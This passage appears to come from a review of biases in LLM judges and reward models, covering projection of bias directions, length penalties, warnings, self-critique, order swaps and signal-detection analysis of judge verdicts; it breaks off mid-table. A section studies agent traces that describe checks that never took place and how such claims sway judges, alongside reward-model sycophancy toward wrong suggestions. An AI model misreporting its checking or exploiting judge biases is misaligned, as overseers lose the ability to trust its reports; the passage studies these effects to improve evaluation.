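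Projecting out an agreement direction can also reduce a model's agreement with correct suggestions. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The gap between the two rates shrank from about 20 points to less than one. On the maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, with the rate rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

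Fein and colleagues explain that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one (AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77), but it separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly in the four newer models. Removing a direction that both kinds of agreement share makes the model less likely to agree with any suggestion, right or wrong.

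The other resistant bias is a preference for text typical of particular language models. The researchers compared each answer's probability under one model with its median probability under several others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

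They argue that style is too entangled with content for a single direction to remove. The evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. They don't report rewards after projecting out style, and in four of the five models, removing one direction left a classifier barely able to detect style, with an AUC of about 0.54. That resembles the result for length in some models. Projection might still reduce style bias, with an unknown loss of accuracy.

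### The same trade with other fixes

Both answers in an RM-Bench Normal pair have the same style, which provides the matched comparison that the maths test only approximates. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that split an activation into many separate features, to find features that respond to Markdown and set them to zero. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two length corrections on FsfairX, another reward model built on Llama. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. Wang and colleagues instead retrained a Gemma reward model on the same preference pairs with different weights.

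| Fix | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting features set to zero | AllenAI-Llama-8B | 90.7% → 87.1% | 75.8% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 50.1% | 70.1% → 70.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% | 71.3% → 73.0% |
| Length trend subtracted | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
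| Retraining on reweighted pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 66.9% → 66.4% |

All four fixes raise accuracy on Hard pairs and lower it on Easy ones, while Normal accuracy changes by less than 2 points. We would expect this if they align the judge's thresholds for plain and elaborate answers without improving its discrimination. Subtracting the length trend reversed the bias in FsfairX, but the average stayed at 71.3%, just as the original and overcorrected judges had the same pooled AUC in the cue-bonus example. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida's own method, which sets cue-related neurons to their median values, avoids most of the loss on Easy pairs but gains at most 2 points on Hard ones.

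The trend method can also weaken the correlation between score and length overall while strengthening it among answers to the same request. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the five reward models from the maths test, using 64 answers to each of 512 everyday requests. Across all answers, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, which are the only ones a user would compare, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, another overcorrection.

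### When length or confidence is informative

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's perceived quality into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, although this made it much longer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Removing everything associated with length could therefore also make a judge ignore useful detail.

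Fein and colleagues found that removing a stated-confidence signal helped one reward model and hurt another. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how well each model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Projecting out the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In the Llama model, removing only half of the component left the correlation at 0.35, and removing one and a half times the component brought it to about zero. The right strength depends on how much of the signal is bias, which a developer can only learn from labelled answers.

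Length projection similarly worsened one model's picks. On the everyday requests, the researchers compared each reward model's picks before and after projection, using a win rate adjusted for length. The new picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. That model had slightly preferred shorter answers, and projection almost eliminated the preference. The removed direction probably contained something useful, although the adjusted win rate can still depend on length.

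Using a corrected score to train another model can have worse consequences. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using Skywork-Llama-8B's scores minus a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty didn't noticeably change accuracy or confidence. They explain the result by saying that shorter answers leave out hedging, which reward models already penalize, but they didn't test this directly.

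They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule out this outcome in general, because the trained model may write answers unlike those in the set. A developer who trains a model with a debiased reward model therefore has to check the trained model's answers for accuracy and for cues other than the one removed.

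## Warnings, self-critique, order swaps and reasoning prompts

Steering and projection need access to a model's activations, but a developer can change any judge's prompt. Two studies from 2026 cover the main options. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests warnings and self-critique, and *Judging the Judges* tests order swaps, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning. Here, a positive verdict means picking the answer with the cue, or the first answer when the cue is position, so a negative c means the judge leans towards the cue.

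### A warning before the verdict or a critique after it

Researchers at the bank Capital One tested three judges on seven cues, with 500 items for each. In their standard prompt, they already told the judge to be objective and avoid bias. The warning added a description of one bias. For citations, they explained that fake references and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct.

Self-critique adds two calls after the judge gives a verdict with the standard prompt. In the first, the same model reads the question, the answers and the verdict, and reasons about whether the named bias affected the choice. In the second, the judge reads this analysis and decides again.

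The table shows four of the cues. The figures are accuracy, except for order, where they are the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same answer in both orders.

| Cue | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
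| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

Fake citations did the most damage, and warnings helped most against them. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 citation pairs wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors but turned about 3 correct verdicts into wrong ones, leaving 47 errors. Self-critique corrected 28 errors and introduced no new ones, leaving 78. By contrast, the warning against self-preference described earlier corrected none of the unjustified votes.

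Across all seven cues, self-critique improved 20 of the 21 scores. Warnings improved 13 and lowered 7, including the formatting scores of all three judges. Each formatting loss was only 2 to 4 verdicts, and scores also vary between runs. In three of the paper's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 with nearly the same self-critique scored 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% on order.

Self-critique fixes fewer citation errors partly because the critic rarely calls a verdict biased. In one pair, the wrong answer cited Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper linking vaccination to autism. Claude Opus 4.6 had picked that answer, and as critic it recognised that the paper was fraudulent. It still found no bias, because the question was about that paper and the answer addressed it directly. The prompt encourages this caution by telling the critic to require clear evidence of bias and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases.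 A looser instruction would probably correct more errors, but it might also overturn some correct verdicts.

Some of the benefit could also come from thinking about the question again. In a generic critique, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 about "any systematic bias" without naming one. This did as well as the specific critique on order and emotional tone, but it gained only 2.0 points on citations, compared with 5.6 for the specific critique, and 0.8 on length, compared with 4.6. Describing all seven biases without saying which one applied worked almost as well on citations and length as naming the right one. For these two cues, the judge therefore seems to need a description of the bias as well as a second look. Asking the judge to reconsider without mentioning bias would show how much the second look contributes on the other cues.

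A separate model can also write the critique. The researchers tried RBD-8B, a small model that another group had trained to detect four of the seven biases. It raised Gemma's accuracy on length from 76% to 89%, but cut Gemma's consistency across orders from 84% to 60%. On the three biases it wasn't trained to detect, it lowered five of nine scores.

### When only the wrong answers have citations

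Three of the seven tests, on citations, confident wording and formatting, are new. To build them, the researchers had a Llama model add the cue to each wrong answer and make the right answer more casual, hesitant or plain. In the citation test, only wrong answers have citations, so a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every cited answer.

The researchers argue that self-critique does worse than the warning on citations because it corrects too few errors, not because it overcorrects. Their evidence is that it never turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. But every correct verdict in this test goes against the cited answer, so overcorrecting against citations would leave those verdicts unchanged. The 3 correct verdicts that the warning turned wrong aren't evidence of overcorrection either. They moved towards the cited answer, which distrust of citations can't explain, so they are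 probably noise.

The test measures false alarms but not hits. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the cited wrong answer 21.2% of the time with the standard prompt and 9.4% with the warning. If it would have picked a cited right answer 95% of the time with the standard prompt, and the warning only moved its threshold, this hit rate would fall to about 87%. Its d′ would stay at 2.4 and its c would go from −0.4 to +0.1, which is almost neutral. In 500 pairs with the citation on the right answer, it would make about 40 new errors, compared with the 59 it avoided in the actual test.

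If the hit rate started at 90%, the same shift would lower it to 78%. The judge would then be slightly more biased against citations than it had been towards them.

The test lacks the reverse condition, in which the right answer has the citation and the wrong answer has none. If the warned judge picked the right answer in clearly fewer than 90.6% of those pairs, the warning would have overcorrected. Overcorrection is a real possibility because the warning tells the judge not to penalise answers for lacking citations but doesn't forbid penalising answers for having them. Zhao and colleagues' two-sided citation test makes a drastic overcorrection unlikely, but not a moderate one.

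The reversed pairs should include real citations as well as invented ones. A judge can reasonably distrust an invented study even when the claim it supports is true, but a judge that distrusts every reference would mark down careful answers.

### Averaging the two orders

To deal with position bias, a developer can have the judge compare the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Let q be how much better answer X seems than answer Y, b the bonus for being first, and e₁ and e₂ the noise in the two calls. The evidence in favour of X is

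X first: q + b + e₁

X second: q − b + e₂

Average: q + (e₁ + e₂)/2

Averaging the judge's scores across both orders cancels the position bonus whatever its size, and the developer doesn't need to know which position the judge favours. Averaging can also improve discrimination. If the noise in the two calls is independent, averaging shrinks its standard deviation by a factor of √2, which raises d′ by about 41%. If the judge misreads an answer in the same way both times, d′ stays the same.

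Suppose the better answer leads by 1 on average, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and b is 0.5. In a single order, the judge picks the first answer in 93% of the pairs where that answer is better and 31% of those where it is worse, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. Averaging the two orders brings c to 0 and, if the noise is independent, raises d′ to 2.8. The table compares averaging with the common alternative of keeping the verdict when both orders agree and declaring a tie otherwise.

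| Rule | Noise in the two calls | Right | Wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order only | | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Average the evidence | Identical | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Average the evidence | Independent | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Tie if the orders disagree | Identical | 69% | 7% | 24% |
| Tie if the orders disagree | Independent | 65% | 2% | 33% |

Real judges seem to be much closer to the case of identical noise. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had 15 LLM judges compare 1,850 pairs with known winners in both orders, then averaged each judge's probabilities across the two orders. For 14 judges, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The other judge lost accuracy because many of its calls failed. With independent noise, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy should have risen from 92.6% to about 98%, but it reached only 92.9%. Some of the benchmark labels are wrong, which hides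 part of any improvement. Even so, the judges evidently make mostly the same mistakes in both orders.

Averaging across both answer orders did help a judge with a strong position bias. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Flash picked whichever answer came second in both orders for 77 pairs, and whichever came first for only 9. Averaging raised its accuracy by 6.1 points on the 270 held-out JudgeBench pairs, the only gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

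A warning against position bias is harder to get right because it has to name the correct position. The one in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* describes a tendency to favour the first answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the favoured position can depend on the layout of the prompt. Four judges compared news summaries of about equal length. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second in both for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A warning that names the first answer could therefore make the bias worse when the article comes after the summaries.

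### Calling every disagreement a tie

*Judging the Judges* uses the tie rule, which keeps only the verdict from each order and discards the strength of the evidence. If the noise is identical in both calls, the verdicts disagree whenever the judge's evidence for either answer, before adding the position bonus b, is smaller than b. The position bonus is then the threshold for a tie, so a judge with a stronger position bias calls more ties.

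In the example, breaking the ties with a coin toss would give 81% correct choices, the same as judging in a single order. Two bare verdicts can remove position bias, but they can't raise the share of correct choices.

The rule does worst where ties are never correct, as on LLMBar, the benchmark in which the worse answers look attractive. After an order swap, a verdict there counts as correct only if the judge was right both times, so the swap can remove correct verdicts but can't add any. Agreement with the labels fell for all five judges, and significantly for three: from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. These drops don't mean the swap made the judges worse at telling good answers from bad.

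In Li and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash judged about 76.0% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly in a single order, but only about 68.3% correctly in both orders. The tie rule would therefore lower its accuracy by almost 8 points, while averaging raised it. For GPT-6 Astra, which almost never changed its verdict, the tie rule would lower accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Repeated voting has the same problem. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B voted four times on each pair, twice in each order. Lowering the temperature made its repeated calls more consistent, so position effects produced more two-against-two splits. Breaking those ties with a coin toss instead of treating them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points, even though the votes were the same.

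A judge can also declare ties itself if the prompt offers the option. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to their simplest prompt, the judges' verdicts depended more on order in six of eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever chose "equal", but offering the option still changed its other choices. With the article first, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order rose from 53% to 70%.

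The "equal" option worked better when the judges scored each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of both summaries first. Compared with scoring each criterion without the option or the analysis, disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. With the analysis but no "equal" option, they picked the same winner in 37% to 73%. So the judges became more consistent largely by declining to choose. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell whether those summaries were equally good.

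### How much of the gain comes from ties

The main test in *Judging the Judges* uses 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, 97 of which people had judged to be ties. With the baseline prompt, the judge gives a verdict with reasons. With the step-by-step prompt, it must write its analysis before the verdict, and with the rubric prompt, it gives scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning. The combined method uses the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in both answer orders, with the tie rule.

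The table shows agreement with the human verdicts, with the number of ties that each judge declared in brackets.

| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% (98) | 58.8% (131) | 65.2% (14) | 69.5% (50) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% (17) | 68.2% (51) | 65.5% (19) | 71.0% (65) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% (14) | 68.0% (67) | 66.0% (16) | 69.5% (80) |
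| GPT-4o | 65.0% (14) | 66.5% (83) | 65.4% (42) | 65.7% (83) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% (12) | 66.7% (54) | 66.2% (12) | 65.5% (62) |

Three gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons. The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.3 points for Claude. The gain from reasoning is less certain because it is significant in a regression but not in a simpler test that compares only the verdicts changed from wrong to right with those changed from right to wrong. The rubric alone changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant.

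All three improvements also introduced new errors. The combined method corrected 69 of Claude's verdicts but made 23 correct ones wrong, and it corrected 47 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's but made 17 wrong. Reasoning alone corrected 62 of Claude's verdicts but made 33 wrong.

The judges may have made these gains without improving at recognising the better answer. A judge that can declare a tie has two thresholds, one for picking each answer, and calls everything between them a tie. Moving the thresholds closer together or further apart changes the judge's agreement with people even if its d′ stays the same.

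Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14. If the 84 ties it gave up were unrelated to human preferences, about 20 of them would have been correct, and people would have preferred one answer in the other 64. If Claude then picked the preferred answer in 50 of those 64, it would gain 50 correct verdicts and lose 20, a net gain of 30. The actual gain was 29, so the drop in ties could explain all of it.

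For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined method added 48 ties and 30 correct verdicts. The new ties would explain this gain too if 36 of them were on pairs that people also called a tie and half of the other 12 replaced correct verdicts. This is plausible, because a judge is more likely to change its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped if they are close in quality.

Claude's gain from the combined method is harder to explain by the number of ties alone. Claude declared 48 fewer ties and gave 46 more correct verdicts. For the drop in ties to account for that gain, nearly every tie it gave up would have to have been wrong, and nearly every choice that replaced one would have to have been right. More likely, its remaining ties were more often correct, it chose between answers more accurately, or both.

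Accuracy on the 303 pairs where people had a preference, with ties and wrong choices counted separately, would help distinguish these explanations. The paper doesn't report it, but the researcher has published every verdict, so others can calculate it.

### What reasoning changes

Step-by-step reasoning also helped Claude Sonnet 4 on LLMBar, where its agreement with the labels rose from 74.0% to 87.0%. The other four judges improved by at most 4 points, and none of their gains were significant. Ties may have contributed here too. If Claude declared a tie as often on LLMBar as on MT-Bench, almost all of its baseline errors were ties, and it could have corrected many of them just by picking a winner. A prompt that only made the judge less likely to choose attractive answers would also raise the score.

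Reasoning seems to matter most for weaker judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the same judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. On its harder questions, the stability of Qwen3-30B's verdicts worsened by 52% without the explanation, while that of the stronger DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same or improved slightly. But stable verdicts can still be wrong, and explaining first can make the judge's token probabilities less informative, as described earlier.

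A fix for one bias can also change another. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain text with the same content. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picks the formatted answer minus the share where it picks the plain one. Reasoning lowered this score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the combined method, which also includes reasoning, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. The combined method produced Claude's largest gain in agreement but did not reduce its preference for Markdown, which was its largest measured bias.

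People prefer formatted answers less strongly than the judges do. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers picked the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The sample is small, and one of the readers was the study's author.

### Padded and truncated answers

*Judging the Judges* also has two sets of answer pairs that test for length bias. In 50 padded pairs, one answer is usually a longer version of the other with no new facts, so a fair judge should have no preference. In 25 truncated pairs, one answer is complete and the other is that answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. A judge that favours length will prefer the padded answers, and one that has come to penalise length should start to pick the truncated ones.

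The study reports both sets for the baseline, step-by-step and combined prompts, but not for the order swap or the rubric alone. A positive score on the padded pairs means the judge prefers the longer answer.

| Judge | Padded: baseline | Step by step | Combined | Truncated: baseline | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
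| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Both prompts made every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro more favourable to padding. Under the combined prompt, GPT-4o went from favouring the shorter answer by a net 2 pairs to favouring the longer one by a net 14. Claude went from mildly preferring short answers to mildly preferring long ones. Most of the individual changes are within the margin of error for 50 pairs, but four of the five judges moved in the same direction.

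The truncated pairs show no sign that the prompts turned the judges against long answers. But they are a weak test, because an answer missing more than half its text is easy to reject, and each of the 25 pairs changes the score by 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall to 88% amounts to only three pairs, and some of those could be ties from the order swap. The study also has no pairs where the longer answer is worse. Such pairs would show whether the stronger preference for padding leads the judges to pick wrong answers.

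A stronger preference for length may even have contributed to the gains on MT-Bench. People often choose the longer of two answers, so a judge that starts to favour longer answers will agree with them more often without getting better at recognising quality. Comparing the gains on pairs of similar length with those on pairs of very different length would test this.

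## Changing what the judge is shown

A developer can also change the material around the answer without changing the judge or its instructions. Options include hiding the answering model's account of its work, labelling the evidence, and adding a second answer for comparison. Rejection is the positive verdict here, so a hit is a flawed answer that the judge rejects and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects. A negative c means that the judge rejects readily.

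### Claims of careful checking

AI systems that work in several steps often return their answer with a trace, a written account of what they did. The trace can describe checks that never took place. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues tested whether such claims sway a judge.

They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews on Yelp. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The judge sees four candidates, some review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either meets all three criteria or fails exactly one, and if it fails one, an excerpt always reveals the failure. Chateau West, for example, fails on price, and the excerpt that reveals this is a complaint about a bad $80 meal.

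The trace had four levels. The first level had no trace, and the second listed four brief steps. The third, a detailed trace, went through the criteria one by one and declared each satisfied. The fourth and longest also claimed to have re-examined one criterion. For a flawed recommendation, this was the criterion it violated. The researchers used the same templates for correct and flawed recommendations, so the test is two-sided. In half of the runs, they also labelled each excerpt with the restaurant it described. Without the labels, a judge couldn't tell which of the four restaurants a complaint about prices referred to.

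Five judges ruled three times on every version, giving 4,551 usable verdicts. The table shows the pooled results without labels.

| Trace | Flawed rejected | Correct rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Longest | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

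The traces didn't help flawed recommendations get past the judges. In about 98% of the hits, the judge named the criterion that the recommendation violated, so the judges weren't catching errors just by rejecting everything. But they rejected more correct recommendations when the trace contained more claims of checking. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the longest trace did no more harm than the detailed one.

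The effect came mainly from three open-weight models:

| Judge | No labels, no trace | No labels, longest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

For the two Claude Opus models without labels, false-alarm rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

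Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the judges' criterion without affecting their competence. The stable d′ in the pooled results seems to support this, but it is estimated from very few verdicts.

### What a perfect hit rate hides

Each judge saw 57 flawed and 57 correct recommendations per condition (19 tasks, three runs each). The published rates and values of c are enough to work out the counts for two of the judges, and from them d′:

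| Judge | Condition | Flawed rejected | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | No trace, no labels | 57 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 2.2 | −1.29 |
| | Longest trace, no labels | 57 of 57 | 55 of 57 | 0.7 | −2.05 |
| | Longest trace, labels | 57 of 57 | 37 of 57 | 2.0 | −1.38 |
| gemma-3-27b | No trace, no labels | 54 of 57 | 21 of 57 | 1.9 | −0.61 |
| | Longest trace, no labels | 57 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 2.2 | −1.29 |
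| | Longest trace, labels | 57 of 57 | 17 of 57 | 2.9 | −0.93 |

The trace cut qwen3-next-80b's d′ by more than two thirds. By the formula, this judge became stricter and also lost most of its discrimination.

That conclusion isn't reliable either. After the usual correction for extreme rates, a hit rate of 57 out of 57 always gives a z(H) of 2.38, however obvious the errors are. With z(H) fixed, d′ is 2.38 − z(FA) and c is −½[2.38 + z(FA)]. Any rise in z(FA) therefore lowers d′ by the same amount and c by half as much, whatever caused the rise.

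Two explanations fit the data. Suppose the errors are so obvious that this judge's true d′ is 4 without a trace. Its expected hit rate is then about 99.999%. If the trace only lowers the threshold, the hit rate gets even closer to 100%. If the trace instead makes correct recommendations look worse, reducing d′ to 2.5, the hit rate stays at 99.999%. The judge would almost certainly reject 57 out of 57 either way.

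The ceiling also explains why the pooled d′ held steady. Without a trace, the judges missed 4 of 285 flawed recommendations, and with the longest trace they missed none. The change in those four verdicts raised z(H) by 0.77, which more than offset the 0.51 rise in z(FA). If the judges had missed the same four with the longest trace, d′ would have fallen from 2.42 to 1.91. Three of the four misses were by gemma-3-27b, whose d′ rose even though it rejected 12 more correct recommendations.

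*Represented but misread* (2026) avoids the problem by treating saturated conditions separately. In 14 comparisons without saturated conditions, manipulations meant to change the models' response bias reliably moved the criterion every time. They reliably moved d′ only three times, by 0.10 on average. This makes a threshold shift the more likely explanation for the traces too, but the paper's manipulations were things like a stated base rate, not claims of checking.

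The judges' stated reasons suggest that both explanations are partly right. Two LLM judges sorted the 934 false alarms by reason, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with them. Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. In about 11%, the judge treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it, as we would expect from a judge with a strict threshold. But in 29%, the judge cited what it took to be evidence against the restaurant, so it judged the correct recommendation to be bad, not just unconfirmed. However, a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict.

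### Tests with harder errors

Subtler errors would separate the two explanations because the hit rate could then change. With the trace, gemma-3-27b's false alarm rate rose from 37% to 58%. If it caught 70% of a set of subtle errors without the trace, and the trace only lowers its threshold, its hit rate should rise to about 85%, assuming the evidence curves are equally wide. If the hit rate stayed at 70%, d′ would have fallen from about 0.86 to 0.32.

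This wouldn't work well for qwen3-next-80b, which rejects almost everything when it sees the longest trace. Graded scores would help more, and the judges in the study rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma-3-27b's confidence averaged 75.6% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3% when it rightly accepted one. For qwen3-next-80b, the figures were 94.4% and 94.9%. An ROC curve also requires the confidence of correct rejections, which the paper doesn't report. If gemma-3-27b is more confident when it rejects flawed recommendations, a user could remove many false alarms by ignoring its low-confidence rejections.

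Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used errors that judges often miss. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% of them right. Judges then saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. The paper reports each type of error as a share of all answers, so we can recover the hit and false-alarm rates:

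| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.6 | +0.5 → +1.4 | 58% → 33% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% | 1.5 → 0.9 | −0.1 → +0.6 | 79% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | +0.3 → +0.2 | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | +0.6 → 0.0 | 63% → 76% |
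| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | +0.4 → −0.6 | 76% → 84% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 became stricter, but its d′ hardly changed. Its accuracy rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a stricter judge was right more often. Tu and colleagues instead take the higher accuracy as a sign that the model used the reasoning to find errors it had overlooked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained accuracy, but it rejected almost half of the correct answers. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

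The changes in d′ have a margin of error of about half a unit, because only 116 of the answers were correct. Only the fall for GLM4-Z1-32B is clearly larger than that. The reasoning seems to have harmed this judge's discrimination as well as making the judge more lenient.

Showing reasoning made some judges stricter and others more lenient. The effect also depends on which model wrote the reasoning: when it came from DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges accepted more answers. Incoherent reasoning can make a judge much stricter. In another set, where 44.8% of the answers were correct, Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. The acceptance rate of DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the correct answers.

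Asking a judge to write more can also make it stricter. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that six code reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain and fix any errors. The share of faulty programs they accepted fell from 1.0% to 0.8%. A pure threshold shift would have lowered it to about 0.5%, but the margin of error includes both that figure and no change. The hit rate was again too close to 100% to show whether discrimination had changed.

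### Labels on the evidence

Labelling each excerpt is an easy fix that leaves the judge's instructions unchanged. With the longest trace, it lowered qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%, and the model missed no errors. Its d′ rose from 0.7 to 2.0, and gemma-3-27b's rose from 2.2 to 2.9.

The ceiling makes these figures as uncertain as the earlier fall, and a more lenient threshold could have produced the same counts. But there is a separate reason to expect better discrimination here. A complaint about high prices counts against a recommendation only if it is about the recommended restaurant. Without labels, the judge can't determine which restaurant the complaint is about, and neither a warning nor a new threshold could supply that information.

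The fix is also incomplete. False alarms still rose with the trace when the evidence had labels, from 5% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. Across all judges and traces, labels cut false alarms from 592 to 342, eliminating the roughly 355 that cited unattributed evidence. However, rejections for lack of positive proof rose from about 60 to about 170, while those citing supposed evidence against the restaurant stayed at about 165. Some judges apparently found another reason to reject the same recommendations when they could no longer cite unattributed evidence.

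The labels in this study were always correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when such information is incomplete. Its judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had already replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some runs a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force.

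| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
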